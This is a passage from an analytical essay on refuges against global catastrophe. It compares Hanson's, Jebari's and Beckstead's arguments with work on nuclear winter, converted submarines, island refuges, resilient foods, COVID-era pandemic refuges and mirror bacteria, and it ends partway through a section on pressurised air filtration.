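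Hanson argued that the value of a tool or skill depends on what surrounds it. A nuclear engineer, for example, may earn millions in a rich country but have nothing to do in a poor one. A hundred people could not run an industrial economy and perhaps could not even sustain farming. Their machines would soon break, and most of their books would describe things they could not make. So Hanson suggested stocking the refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, along with the tools they find useful. They might rotate in from a protected region where they lived simply and kept their skills fresh. He also wanted trials in which people spent long periods isolated near a refuge, to test whether it could return them to a simple way of life that lasted.

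Hanson expected humanity to regain its present numbers and productivity within 20,000 years once the survivors were growing as fast as early farmers, whose population doubled every thousand years. Twenty doublings would turn a thousand farmers into a billion, so the estimate is about right, but it leaves out the time before farming. The population of prehistoric hunter-gatherers doubled only every 250,000 years, though survivors with an empty planet and already domesticated crops would surely grow faster.

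Hanson thought that, on a cosmic scale, it makes little difference whether recovery takes 1,000 years or 100,000. But slow recovery is itself dangerous, because a group of a hundred can die out in one bad winter or epidemic, and it remains vulnerable until it has grown and spread. Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks: Exploring a Robust Risk Reduction Strategy*, makes this point and would stock a refuge with very different things: solar panels, indoor growing equipment, machines that can print utensils, practical manuals, and databases holding as much science and culture as possible.

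The two packing lists reflect a disagreement about coal and oil. Jebari fears that survivors could not industrialise again because people have already used up the easily reached fuel. Hanson thinks this would matter little, because growth rates today do not seem to depend much on natural resources. His evidence comes from countries that can buy fuel abroad, which survivors could not do. But survivors would not need much coal for thousands of years, and the ruins would be full of refined metal. Hanson seems right that a hundred people would have no use for a factory, but he undervalues books, since even a tiny village could use a manual on clean water, crop rotation and childbirth.

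### A lifeboat for unforeseen disasters

In a passage of *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) that Beckstead quotes, Jason Matheny suggests that refuges on Earth may be more cost-effective than refuges in space, and says he knows of no remote, self-sufficient and permanently occupied refuge against a range of extinction threats. He accepts that a hundred people would need thousands of years to repopulate the planet, but calls this a small setback compared to extinction. In an essay excerpted on the website of IEET, a technology think tank, Matheny, Anders Sandberg and Milan Ćirković say that colonising space sooner may be the most effective protection of all, because widespread species are harder to wipe out, but that refuges on Earth would probably be cheaper.

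Jebari supplied the fullest argument for building a refuge. He was interested in "black swan extinction events", disasters that nobody has thought of and whose probability nobody can calculate. Engineers face a milder version of this problem. They know that a complicated system will sometimes fail in a way they did not predict, so they add barriers to limit the damage. Each barrier should be enough by itself, and no two should fail for the same reason. A medieval castle had a moat, walls, defenders with boiling oil, and perhaps a secret way out, which is the role a refuge would play for humanity.

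Jebari wanted about 150 people in each refuge, because this is one estimate of how many stable relationships a person can maintain. They would be of childbearing age, and the government would draft them at random, as it drafts jurors, for about a year at a time. Indoor farms and fish tanks would feed them for at least a few decades. A small nuclear reactor, of a kind designed to run for 30 years without refuelling, would supply electricity. Frozen embryos would add genetic variety. The occupants could seal the doors from inside, and the location would be a state secret. A random draft would make that secret hard to keep, because about 1,500 citizens would learn the location every ten years.

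He insisted on continuous occupation because an infected person who felt well might otherwise carry a disease in at the last moment. He criticised Hanson's shelters for this fault, but the hunter-gatherers in the mine would already be inside. The criticism does fit Hanson's later idea, described in his blog post *Refuge Markets*, of selling tickets to a refuge. Ordinary bets on the end of the world don't work because nobody would be left to collect, but a ticket would be worth most in that situation, so its price might serve as a warning. Ticket-holders who rushed in during an outbreak could bring the disease with them.

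Jebari compared the cost of his refuge with that of an Ohio-class submarine, which carries a crew of 155 and costs $2 billion. At that price, the refuge would be far cheaper than a Moon colony. One estimate for a four-person lunar base was $35 billion to build and $7.35 billion a year to run. Scaling this up to 80 people gives $700 billion and about $150 billion a year. This probably overstates the colony's cost, since 80 colonists would not need twenty separate launch systems or designs. The refuge might also cost more than a submarine, which grows no food and returns to port for repairs. But even if the refuge cost ten times as much as the submarine, the colony's estimated construction cost per person would have to fall by a factor of more than 60 to match it. Jebari also doubted whether pregnancy was possible in lunar gravity, a problem that a refuge on Earth would not have.

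### Beckstead's three conditions

According to Beckstead, the distinctive case for a refuge requires three things: a global catastrophe must happen, the people in the refuge must survive it, and they must then have some advantage that lets them help civilisation recover when people outside could not have done so without them. The third condition is the hardest to meet. A refuge that withstood nine catastrophes in ten would still achieve very little if people elsewhere would have recovered anyway in 99 cases out of 100.

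Beckstead collected disasters from general works on the subject, including Hanson's and Jebari's, and assessed them one at a time.

| Type of disaster | Examples | What a refuge could add |
|---|---|---|
| Overkill | Runaway AI, grey goo, hostile aliens, a physics experiment that destroys the Earth | Nothing, since its occupants would die too |
| Underkill | Earthquakes, hurricanes | Nothing, since plenty of people would be left elsewhere |
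| Lasting environmental damage | Climate change, supernovae, gamma-ray bursts | Little, since conditions outside would still be bad when the doors opened |
| Sole survivors | Possibly an engineered pandemic or a cobalt bomb | Humanity's only survivors |
| Food crisis | Asteroid, supervolcano, nuclear winter | Food that hungry outsiders could not take |
| Social collapse | A pandemic or war worse than any so far | People, food and skills already in one place |

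A power law fitted to smaller events cannot establish that larger ones are possible. Hanson's formula allows for an earthquake of any size, but rock breaks under enough pressure, which limits earthquakes to a magnitude of not much more than 9.6. An earthquake of about that size struck Chile in 1960 and was nowhere near a global catastrophe. This is a good reason to drop earthquakes from Hanson's list, but it does little to weaken his example, which uses wars, because weapons have no comparable natural limit.

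The case for refuges is clearest for catastrophes that only their occupants would be likely to survive. Beckstead found just two candidates. One is a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon with a cobalt casing that the explosion would turn into a radioactive form that decays by half every 5.26 years. Jebari thought it could keep an area lethal for about 60 years, long enough for the radioactivity to fall by a factor of more than 2,000. People with several decades of food underground might outlast it. But no public record shows that anyone has built such a bomb, and two analyses, one from 1950 and one more recent, cast doubt on whether the cobalt would spread evenly enough to kill everyone.

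The other candidate, an engineered pandemic, would have to reach more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples who can feed themselves without modern technology. Beckstead can imagine someone spraying a pathogen on them from aircraft, or designing one that animals carry, but he thinks reaching them would take a special effort. Whether a sealed shelter could protect people better than a remote forest depends on the pathogen's biology.

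Uncontacted peoples are one of several groups that already serve some of the purposes of a refuge. Switzerland has about 300,000 communal bunkers, enough for its whole population. The United States spent billions of dollars during the Cold War on bunkers for its leaders. Nuclear submarines each carry a crew of more than a hundred. Radius Engineering, a private builder, estimated that 10,000 people had access to its shelters. Another company, Vivos, planned to store sperm and eggs in its shelters, much as Hanson had suggested.

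Some of these are poor substitutes for a purpose-built refuge. Leaders might not reach their bunkers before the missiles landed, and Mount Weather, one of the main American sites, was at first for men only. The navy chose its first women for attack submarines only shortly before Beckstead wrote. Most of the shelters hold no more than about a year's food. Their weaknesses differ, however, so they are more useful together than any one of them would be alone. Jebari's principle was that barriers should not share a cause of failure, and by that standard a country with bunkers and submarines already has some of what he wanted.

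In a food crisis, a refuge could not add noticeably to the world's supplies, because grain stores, livestock, fisheries and shops would hold far more. Beckstead suggests it might still help if the remaining food could keep some people alive but not everyone. People might then share the food equally or fight over it until nobody had enough. A secret, isolated store could avoid both outcomes. An armed group that seized and defended a grain silo could too, but a government would find it hard to recommend that plan.

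Beckstead thinks it extremely likely that more than 1 person in 10,000 would survive a social collapse. In 2014 that would have meant over 700,000 people, so a hundred more in a mine would barely change the total. Many of the survivors would be farmers, hunters and people who already lived off the land. The refuge might still be unusual in having people, food, equipment and the right skills in one place, with some agreement about who was in charge. Beckstead considers this one of the more promising arguments for refuges, and it is close to the point about distance in Hanson's model.

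Overall, he thinks refuges probably do less good than ordinary work on biosecurity and nuclear security, more widespread food stocks and survival skills, or ways to expand food production quickly in a crisis. He presents this ranking as a conjecture and does not calculate it. Baum and colleagues are more hopeful, and think isolated refuges that meet certain design criteria could keep people alive through many kinds of catastrophe.

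### What the unforeseen disaster rescues

Beckstead's list contains only known disasters, so it can't directly address Jebari's worry about unforeseen ones. Beckstead replies that known disasters are nearly always too destructive for a refuge, too mild to need one, or dangerous mainly through hunger and collapse, and he expects unknown disasters to be similar.

This is a reasonable guess for natural disasters, which people have studied for a long time, but a weaker one for new technology. A list of threats drawn up in 1900 could not have included a cobalt bomb or an engineered virus, yet these are the two cases in which Beckstead allows that a refuge might hold the last survivors. Other inventions on his list, such as AI and grey goo, fall under overkill. Judging from that small sample, there is a fair chance that a refuge would be useful against an unforeseen weapon. Mirror bacteria, which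 biologists began to warn about prominently in 2024, were on neither man's list, and a sealed shelter might be one of the few defences against them.

Jebari's reply therefore supports a particular kind of refuge, one that is occupied when the disaster begins, sealed against outside air and infection, and able to feed its people for decades. It would need these features because an unforeseen threat that spared bunkers but killed everyone else would probably spread through the environment or from person to person. The argument gives little support to an ordinary bunker with a year of tinned food. It also doesn't show how much a government should spend. From the huge value of the future, Jebari concludes only that such strategies deserve exploring. Justifying spending $20 billion on a refuge rather than on vaccines would require at least a rough probability.

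### Recovery after a collapse

Several later writers have examined what happens to people who survive a disaster but lose the society around them, which Hanson's soft cutoff reduces to a single ratio. The forum post *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* uses a rough calculation to conclude that the survivors would either remain above the minimum viable population or find one another, even if they had to cross distances as large as England or Wales. It expresses more confidence in cases where people still have long-distance transport or radio, or all live in one region such as the Southern Hemisphere. The main doubts are whether further shocks would be worse than expected and whether groups might deliberately avoid one another.

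If that is right, Hanson's ratio of one in fifty is probably too pessimistic, and a refuge adds less by keeping people alive. The second doubt favors a refuge, because frightened bands may well hide from strangers, whereas a hundred people who have lived together under agreed rules do not need to find each other. A known meeting place could provide the same benefit without a bunker, and *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* considers islands for this role.

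Some people infer from prehistory that humanity would survive a catastrophe. Beckstead notes that our ancestors survived the Toba supervolcano about 74,000 years ago and many similar eruptions before it. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, finds flaws in this reasoning and argues that natural risks may be significantly larger than earlier analyses found. The objection is strongest for people who depend on modern supply chains, since the survivors of Toba did not rely on electricity. It is weaker for uncontacted peoples, who live more as those ancestors did.

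Their survival would prevent extinction but might not restore civilisation. Beckstead takes this possibility seriously because the historian Joel Mokyr argued that advanced technology depended on a particular set of cultural practices around science and industry, which might never have arisen if they had not arisen in Europe. If Mokyr is right, a refuge might most need people who know how to run an experiment and record the result.

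That reverses Hanson's priorities. He wanted hunter-gatherers in the refuge because a hundred survivors would have to live like them. But the disasters most likely to spare a mine would often spare some remote forests too, so hunter-gatherers would already survive elsewhere and those in the refuge would add little. Jebari's engineers, doctors and databases would be scarcer. Their knowledge would be useless if the group starved in the first winter, so the refuge would also need several experienced farmers, and some way to teach the next generation to value books they could not yet use. Keeping that up over many generations may be the hardest task, and nobody has shown that a small group could do it.

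A less severe collapse might leave millions of people and most of the world's buildings, farms and mines. In the discussion around *Update on civilizational collapse research*, one participant argued that states' capacity to plan and coordinate may then matter as much as population, citing Germany and Japan after the Second World War. Hanson similarly writes that places where people cooperate well can recover quickly from wars that destroy much of what they own. Germany and Japan also had help from countries that the war had damaged less, which would not be available after a global collapse. Even so, if many towns survived, a plan for reconnecting them could help more than another well-stocked refuge in a mine.

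GCRI, a research institute where Baum works, points out that the aftermath may look much the same whatever caused the disaster, so people can prepare for it as a single problem. This addresses Jebari's concern about unforeseen disasters without requiring a refuge. Hand tools, seeds, food stocks and farming skills spread over thousands of villages would be useful after a war, a plague or something nobody had imagined. They would not help if everyone outside a refuge died, but they would help in many more of the disasters in Beckstead's table than a refuge would, and in most of those disasters losing some of the villages would not matter.

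## Surviving nuclear winter: buried refuges, islands and emergency food

A large nuclear war might cause several years in a row with no growing season, when seeds and farming skills would be of little use. A refuge with its own food seems well suited to this situation, although Beckstead doubted that one would add much in a food crisis. How much it would add depends on how cold the world would get and how many people elsewhere could still find food.

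### From burning cities to failed harvests

*Public health and nuclear winter* explains that a nuclear winter would last for years because very large fires can push smoke into the stratosphere, above the clouds, where rain can't wash it out. Black soot causes most of the damage because it absorbs sunlight, heats the air around it and rises even higher. Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 rose in the same way on a small scale. It stayed up for months but held at most 20,000 tonnes of soot.

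In 2022 a team of climate, crop and fishery modellers simulated six wars that would produce at least 250 times as much, five between India and Pakistan and one between Russia and the United States with its allies. The team used a climate model's projections of cooling, dimming and lost rainfall to estimate harvests and fish catches, then calculated how many people each country could feed in the second year, once its stores were gone.

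| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons on cities | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

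In the smallest war, temperatures over cropland fall by up to 1.5°C and calories from the main crops fall by 7%. In the largest, temperatures fall by up to 14.8°C and calories by about 90%. The cold is worst in the first few years and lasts for about a decade.

The last column counts the people who would have no food if all food trade stopped, half of the grain now fed to animals went to people, and each country kept as many citizens as possible alive on 1,911 kilocalories a day. It is not a forecast of deaths, because real governments might ration less well and the model leaves out other factors. Killing frosts, stronger ultraviolet light, and shortages of fuel and fertiliser would all raise the death toll, while greenhouses, hardier crops and food made without sunlight would lower it.

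Even the largest war modelled would leave enough food for about 1.4 billion of the model's 6.7 billion people. In the smaller wars, the shortage is largely a problem of distribution. With 47 million tonnes of soot, there would be enough for everyone if people ate all the crops now fed to animals, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the world. Such sharing is unlikely while exporting countries are closing their ports, but the estimate implies that a working grain trade could save far more people than bunkers could.

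### The dispute over soot

All these figures rest on an amount of soot that nobody has measured. Modellers have to estimate it as a product:

soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that burns × soot per tonne burned × share of the soot that gets high enough.

Small errors in these factors compound because the factors are multiplied together. If each of the last four were 30% lower than assumed (a figure chosen for illustration), the soot estimate would fall to 0.7⁴, or 24%, of its original value. The largest war would then produce 36 million tonnes instead of 150 million, and about 2 billion people would go without food instead of 5.3 billion. The factors could also be higher than assumed.

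*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent National Academies review requested by the US Congress, gives no single figure. The review committee ran no models of its own and did not cover fallout. It found especially large uncertainties in the fires and in human behaviour. Cities burned in the 1940s may be poor guides to modern ones, and researchers do not know how much of the soot would be washed out by rain. The committee proposed four scenarios for future modelling, with 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and one. The largest is less than half the size of the largest war in the 2022 simulation, and the committee thought a country more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it.

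Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that, at the study's launch, the Academies advised researchers to concentrate less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes. That is good advice for civil defence but less helpful for anyone worried about extinction, because extinction, if a nuclear war could cause it at all, would be one of the extreme cases.

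Ross (2025) reports in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that researchers at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe cooling, while scientists at Livermore and Los Alamos, which design American nuclear weapons, have generally doubted it. The published studies largely agree that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would chill the planet, but disagree about whether it would get there. Ross argues that the weapons laboratories have an interest in the answer, since a winter that starved the attacker would make a first strike pointless. That interest is a reason to check their work, but it doesn't show how high smoke would rise, and Ross accepts that the scientists who first warned of nuclear winter were not politically neutral either. A United Nations panel is due to publish a study in 2027, the UN's first on the subject since 1988. For now, planners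 have to treat the 150-million-tonne winter as possible but far from certain.

### A refuge that does without the surface

Baum and colleagues designed for conditions worse than these. Their gold standard is "surface-independence", meaning complete isolation from the Earth's surface, whether underground, under water or in space. Some of the other qualities they want conflict. For example, the refuge should be secret, but people who are not yet inside should be able to reach it.

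Food is the first engineering problem for a refuge. Stored food is simple but takes up a lot of room. Growing plants freshens the air but could make the refuge more dependent on the surface. Baum and colleagues see great promise in making food chemically, which takes less energy than growing it, though the result may be less pleasant to eat.

Someone who eats 2,100 kilocalories a day takes in energy at a rate of about 100 watts, so a hundred people need about 10 kilowatts. If growing crops under lamps converts 1% of the electricity into food energy and chemical synthesis converts 10% (both figures are assumptions), the lamps would need about 1,000 kilowatts and the synthesis about 100.

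Almost all of this power ends up as heat, and rock carries heat away slowly. Once the rock around it has warmed up, a round chamber of radius R loses heat at the rate

Q = 4πkRΔT,

where k is the conductivity of the rock and ΔT is how much warmer the chamber is than rock far away. A chamber with a radius of 20 metres, 20°C warmer than ordinary rock (k = 2.5 watts per metre per degree), loses about 13 kilowatts. The bodies of a hundred people give off 10. So people living on tinned food with very little electricity could just about rely on the walls to keep them cool. If they made their food chemically, the chamber would have to be eight times as wide. A nuclear reactor would make matters worse, since it typically gives off about two kilowatts of waste heat for each kilowatt of electricity.

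Baum and colleagues therefore suggest running networks of pipes into the rock, or building near flowing groundwater or in ice. Water removes heat far better than rock. A flow of 2.4 litres a second, warmed by 10°C, would carry away the chemical plant's 100 kilowatts. Ice would also work, but the refuge would melt a 22-metre cube of it every year. *Analyses of Heat Dissipation Techniques for Protective Shelters* (Stephenson and Herndon, 1963) compares seven ways to cool a shelter for a hundred people, including buried water pipes, crushed rock, well water and stored ice. Going deeper makes cooling harder, because rock gets about 25°C warmer with each kilometre.

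Surviving a nuclear winter would not require most of this design. People could breathe filtered outside air, which would be cold enough for a fan to replace the cooling pipes. They would need food for about ten years. At 600 grams of dry rice a day each, a hundred people would eat about 220 tonnes, which would fit in a room ten metres square and three metres high. They would also need fat, protein and vitamins, but even three such rooms would take up no more space than a modest warehouse. A well-hidden cellar with a very large food store would therefore protect them nearly as well as a surface-independent refuge. The expensive parts of the design are for disasters that make the air dangerous.

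### Converted submarines

A submarine can easily shed heat because the surrounding water averages about 6°C. *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* estimates the costs of options ranging from existing navy boats to a fleet with its own islands.

| Option | People | Time without the surface | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military submarines with extra supplies and more women in the crew | about 1,000 | 4 months | $1–100 million |
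| One old submarine converted | 100–300 | 6 months | about $1 billion |
| One new submarine built as a refuge | 200–500 | 2 years or more | $2 billion |
| About ten such submarines | 2,000–5,000 | 2 years or more | $100 billion |
| The same fleet with a port island for each | 2,000–5,000 | 50 years | $200 billion |

These figures are preliminary, and some look too low. The same paper puts the price of one of the US Navy's new Columbia-class submarines at $6 billion, three times its figure for a purpose-built refuge.

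The paper's main example is the older Ohio class, which the navy was due to start retiring in 2029. Removing an Ohio's 24 missiles, at 59 tonnes each, would free 1,416 tonnes for supplies. A crew of 155 using 5 kilograms each per day would use that up in 1,827 days, or five years, which is ten times the table's figure for a converted boat. This calculation is based on weight, but food takes up more space per tonne than solid rocket fuel, so the boat might run out of room first. Five years is also about the longest that a present-day submarine can go without an overhaul in port, and there may be no port left to do one. Even with five years of supplies, the crew would have to come ashore about halfway through a ten-year winter.

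Missile submarines would also be fighting the war. An enemy would try to sink them, and their crews might have orders to fire. Turchin and Green, who wrote the paper, would avoid this by stripping a retired boat of its weapons, painting it yellow, giving it an international crew and having it broadcast a signal that distinguishes it from warships. They put the chance that submarines would save humanity at 1–10%, depending on the catastrophe. Given those odds, stocking boats that already go to sea with extra seeds, tools and books seems worth the money. A billion-dollar conversion, at about $6.5 million a berth, is harder to justify, since they also expect that more people would survive on land in the most plausible catastrophes.

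### Islands that might still have harvests

Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, looked for remote places with fresh water, high ground, a harbour and preferably no airport. One of their favourites is Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean with a scientific station of about 45 people and some 3,000 sheep. The round trip by ship from Réunion takes 28 days. The winds around Antarctica might delay the arrival of fallout from a northern war. But Kerguelen has no large trees, so survivors might never be able to build a ship and leave. It is also already cold, and Turchin and Green warn that a fall of a few degrees could bury islands near the poles in ice. For an extreme nuclear winter, they suggest tropical islands, which would be surrounded by warm sea.

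Researchers in New Zealand considered whole countries instead. They first worked out which island nations could feed themselves through a severe nuclear winter, then compared these nations on published measures of resilience. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu did best. Australia also did well in the 2022 simulation. Wheat supplies almost half its calories when trade stops, and the wheat harvest falls only slightly or even grows because cooler weather suits the crop. The model does not include killing frosts, so farmers should not rely on this result too heavily.

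Large islands may be more vulnerable to shortages of fuel, medicines and spare parts than of food. *No Place to Hide?* finds that the sea shields these islands from extreme temperatures and makes them easy to close off, but that fuel and medicines can quickly run short where no local industry makes them. New Zealand has imported all its refined fuel since its only refinery closed in 2022, and its farms need diesel for tractors and for the lorries that take food to the cities. The New Zealand researchers also found that the country could not make many essential parts. Even a country with enough food could collapse if it could not transport grain or repair its power stations.

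Much of this work assumes a very severe scenario. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, which looks for crops that could feed New Zealand through a nuclear winter, assumes that all trade ends, even with Australia, and does not count the milk powder and frozen meat waiting for export. The two countries would have strong reasons to keep trading if their ports and ships still worked. But Australia hosts American military facilities that an enemy might bomb, and both countries could face large numbers of hungry refugees.

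Australia and New Zealand together have more than 30 million people, with universities, hospitals and factories. Humanity's future would depend on a buried refuge for a hundred people only if society collapsed in both countries and everywhere else. Stocks of fuel, medicines and spare parts in New Zealand would make such a collapse less likely and would also help in smaller emergencies.

### Food with little or no sunlight

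Relying on islands would leave billions of people elsewhere to starve. Resilient foods, which can be produced with little sunlight, are meant to feed them too. *Alternative foods as a solution to global food supply catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Pearce, 2016) describes several kinds. Factories can feed natural gas to methane-eating bacteria, then dry the bacteria into a protein-rich powder, which companies already sell as animal feed. People can also use the energy stored in wood and leaves, by growing mushrooms on dead trees or using enzymes to turn plant fibre into sugar. Crops can also grow under lamps, but this wastes so much energy that it suits vegetables better than staples. Other proposals include growing seaweed, which copes well with dim light, and moving hardy crops towards the tropics.

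*Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* concludes that emergency foods could provide adequate diets even in the most extreme cases, if production grows fast enough. It finds no life-threatening deficiencies, though people would probably run short of some nutrients.

*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (Richards, 2025) gives the most detailed costs, for a scenario in which all farming stops at once and never restarts. Feeding the whole United States on gas-eating bacteria would take about 16% of the country's yearly natural gas production, 6% of its electricity and $530 billion worth of factories. The factories would cost roughly $1,560 per person, about one four-thousandth of the price of a berth in a converted submarine. The main difficulty is that people might run out of food before the factories opened if the disaster struck when food stores were at their lowest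 point in the year.

Richards was not writing about a war in which the United States was a target. If 4,400 warheads hit cities in the northern powers, many of the engineers, pipelines and power stations the plan needs would be gone. The plan therefore seems better suited to gas-producing countries that escaped attack, or to a smaller war on another continent. The 2022 modellers also thought such changes would be hard to make in time for the second year. Pilot factories and written plans would cost little by comparison, but they have to exist before the war. Some supporters argue that resilient foods protect the long-term future about as cheaply as AI safety research.

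*Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a study of space settlements, also treats war and other events that could block sunlight as reasons to protect food, energy and distribution on Earth. It adds that a war could cut off the launches and institutions that sustain a refuge in space.

Feeding billions of people also makes extinction less likely. States that can feed their citizens have less reason to go on fighting, and their people can keep using the skills that a refuge would try to preserve on paper. But a single coordinated programme might fail everywhere at once, and a refuge of a few hundred people with its own food stores would not depend on it.

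### Could a nuclear war kill everyone?

Nuclear winter would probably not cause human extinction by itself. The winter would have to be far worse than the most severe one in the 2022 simulation, or the survivors would have to fail in nearly every country that could still grow food. Fallout might cause extinction even if the cold did not. Turchin and Green think Beckstead underrated this danger, and they cite a Russian nuclear torpedo that they describe as a cobalt weapon. But poisoning every continent would take far more than a weapon that poisons a coastline. A second disaster is a more believable cause of extinction, such as an engineered disease that a losing side releases, or one that escapes when nobody is left to guard the laboratory.

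The value of a refuge then depends on c × g × e, the product of the chances that a threat causes a catastrophe, that the catastrophe becomes global and that it kills everyone. *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* cites estimates of about 1% a year for an accidental nuclear war, with a range of 0.3–3%. At a steady 1% a year, the chance of at least one such war in a century is 63%. If one such war in 10,000 would end humanity without a refuge, the risk of extinction over the century would be about 6 in 100,000. The 1-in-10,000 figure is invented, and it overstates the value of refuges if most of these wars would be small. A refuge that saved humanity in one in ten of the wars that would otherwise end it, the top of Turchin and Green's range for submarines, would lower the extinction risk by about 6 in a million.

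Preventing one nuclear war in ten would lower the risk of extinction by the same amount and also spare the people the war would have burned or starved. However, no known way of spending money would reliably prevent that many wars, while a navy could certainly buy a submarine. It is more useful to compare the submarine with cheaper ways to improve the survivors' chances. Seeds and tools aboard existing submarines, or a reserve of fuel and spare parts in New Zealand, might achieve much of the same reduction for a small part of the price, so nuclear war alone is a weak reason to build a refuge from scratch.

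## Sealed shelters against engineered pandemics and mirror bacteria

Refuges look strongest against disease. A sealed shelter protects its occupants from infection far better than from hunger, and a pandemic that killed nearly everyone would leave farms, warehouses and machines intact. Survivors could come out to find tinned food and fuel, which they couldn't count on after years of nuclear winter. Beckstead counted an engineered pandemic among the few disasters that only a refuge's occupants might survive. The danger may be growing, because AI widens the range of people who could make a biological weapon, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

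A shelter's requirements depend on how the pathogen spreads. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes three severe cases. A fast pathogen passes from person to person before vaccines and drugs are ready. A silent one infects much of the population before anyone looks ill. A saturating one multiplies in the environment until the outdoor air is dangerous to breathe.

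### Closing the door in time

A refuge from a fast pathogen needs distance, stored food and a quarantine for anyone who arrives. It doesn't need special air filters if the nearest infected person is miles away. The occupants can come out when there is nobody left for the disease to infect or when there is a vaccine, though they might have to wait much longer if animals also carry the disease.

A quarantine works only if it lasts longer than a carrier can go without symptoms, or if a test finds the infection sooner. HIV usually takes eight to ten years to cause severe illness, which is too long for people to wait in quarantine. A refuge that fills at the last moment therefore depends on someone discovering early that a pathogen is spreading without symptoms. Suppose a hundred people picked at random enter without a useful test. If 0.1% of the population carries the infection, the chance that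 nobody brings it in is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90%. At 1% the chance is 37%, and at 5% it is less than 1%.

Jebari's permanently occupied refuge would avoid a last-minute rush, but each year's replacements could bring in an asymptomatic infection. Longer shifts would reduce this risk but place a greater burden on the people drafted.

### Places that kept COVID-19 out

Some governments turned whole territories into refuges during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Pandemic Refuges* (Baum and Adams, 2022) studies two of them, China and Western Australia. By 18 January 2022, Western Australia had officially recorded 49 cases per 100,000 people, against 8,011 in New South Wales and 19,553 in the United States. China reported 9. Some doubt China's statistics, and outside researchers estimated its true figure at about 1,358, but this was still far below their estimate of 98,556 for the United States.

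Western Australia kept its border closed for almost two years, until March 2022. It exported iron ore throughout, and it was the only Australian state whose economy grew in 2019–20. China had a harder task because it has land borders with 14 countries. When two people carried the virus across from Myanmar, officials tested more than 280,000 residents.

Baum and Adams conclude that pandemic refuges are workable and don't have to be islands. They favour "open" refuges, which keep trading under strict quarantine and so can help people outside. The case for open refuges weakened when the more infectious Omicron variant arrived. Western Australia opened up after vaccinating its people, and a lockdown in Shanghai was so strict that it caused food shortages. In a postscript, Baum and Adams suggest that only a refuge with no outside contact may be able to keep out something as infectious as Omicron.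 China dropped most of its controls in December 2022, and the virus quickly spread through the country.

A deadlier disease would give people more reason to keep a border shut, but it might also kill the guards and dock workers the refuge depends on. Even so, a state of 2.7 million people with its own mines and hospitals would do far more for recovery than a hundred people in a bunker. If governments can keep such places sealed, small shelters add little against a fast pathogen. Border closures are much weaker against a pathogen that spreads unnoticed, because both governments acted only after doctors had found the virus. Closures would do almost nothing against a pathogen carried by the wind.

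### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, but some biologists wanted to, partly out of curiosity and partly because mirror molecules may be useful in medicine.

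In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Their paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), explains that the immune systems of people, animals and plants recognise and break down invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, and may fail when the shapes are reversed. Many of the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check would also be unable to attack mirror bacteria. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Some of them had hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most were at first sceptical that the danger was serious.

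They doubted that safeguards would be reliable. A bacterium designed to die outside the laboratory might evolve to survive there, or somebody might remove the safeguard. Drugs and resistant crops could protect some people and fields, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean.

The damage a release would do is very uncertain. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran the biosecurity programme at the foundation Open Philanthropy, told 80,000 Hours in August 2025 that he put the chance of catastrophe above 10% but not above 80%. He pointed out that mirror bacteria would have handicaps, since they could use fewer nutrients and could not swap genes with other bacteria. He expected them to be present in trace amounts nearly everywhere, but not to take over the soil completely.

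Adamala and colleagues thought the ability to make mirror life was at least a decade away, and *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years, though AI could shorten both estimates. Adamala's group asked governments to ban research aimed at creating mirror life and funders not to support it. By August 2025, according to Snyder-Beattie, scientists in the field almost all agreed not to build mirror bacteria, including most of those who had once wanted to. They were still debating which related research to rule out, because many mirror molecules are harmless and useful, while some complex cell parts would bring a reckless group too close to building the bacteria.

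Snyder-Beattie guessed that this agreement had cut the risk of extinction by a factor of two to four, from 1–2% to perhaps 0.25%. Those figures imply a remaining risk of 0.25% to 1%, so he quoted the most optimistic result. But even halving the risk is impressive for a few years of meetings and papers, and it would be hard for a shelter programme to achieve as much with similar effort.

### Filtered air under pressure

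If prevention failed, a shelter would have to clean all the air its occupants breathed. A fan draws outdoor air through fine filters and keeps the pressure inside slightly higher than outside, so air leaks outwards through any cracks. The US government's *CBR Threat Protection* (2020) puts pressurised safe rooms in a separate class, because filters alone do not stop contaminated air from seeping in.

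Patel and colleagues give a formula for the result:

indoor concentration ÷ outdoor concentration = (Q(1 − E) + L) / (λ + Q + L).

Q is the filtered air supplied, L is the unfiltered air that leaks in, and λ is the rate at which purifiers clean the indoor air, all in room volumes per hour. E is the share of bacteria that the supply filters catch.

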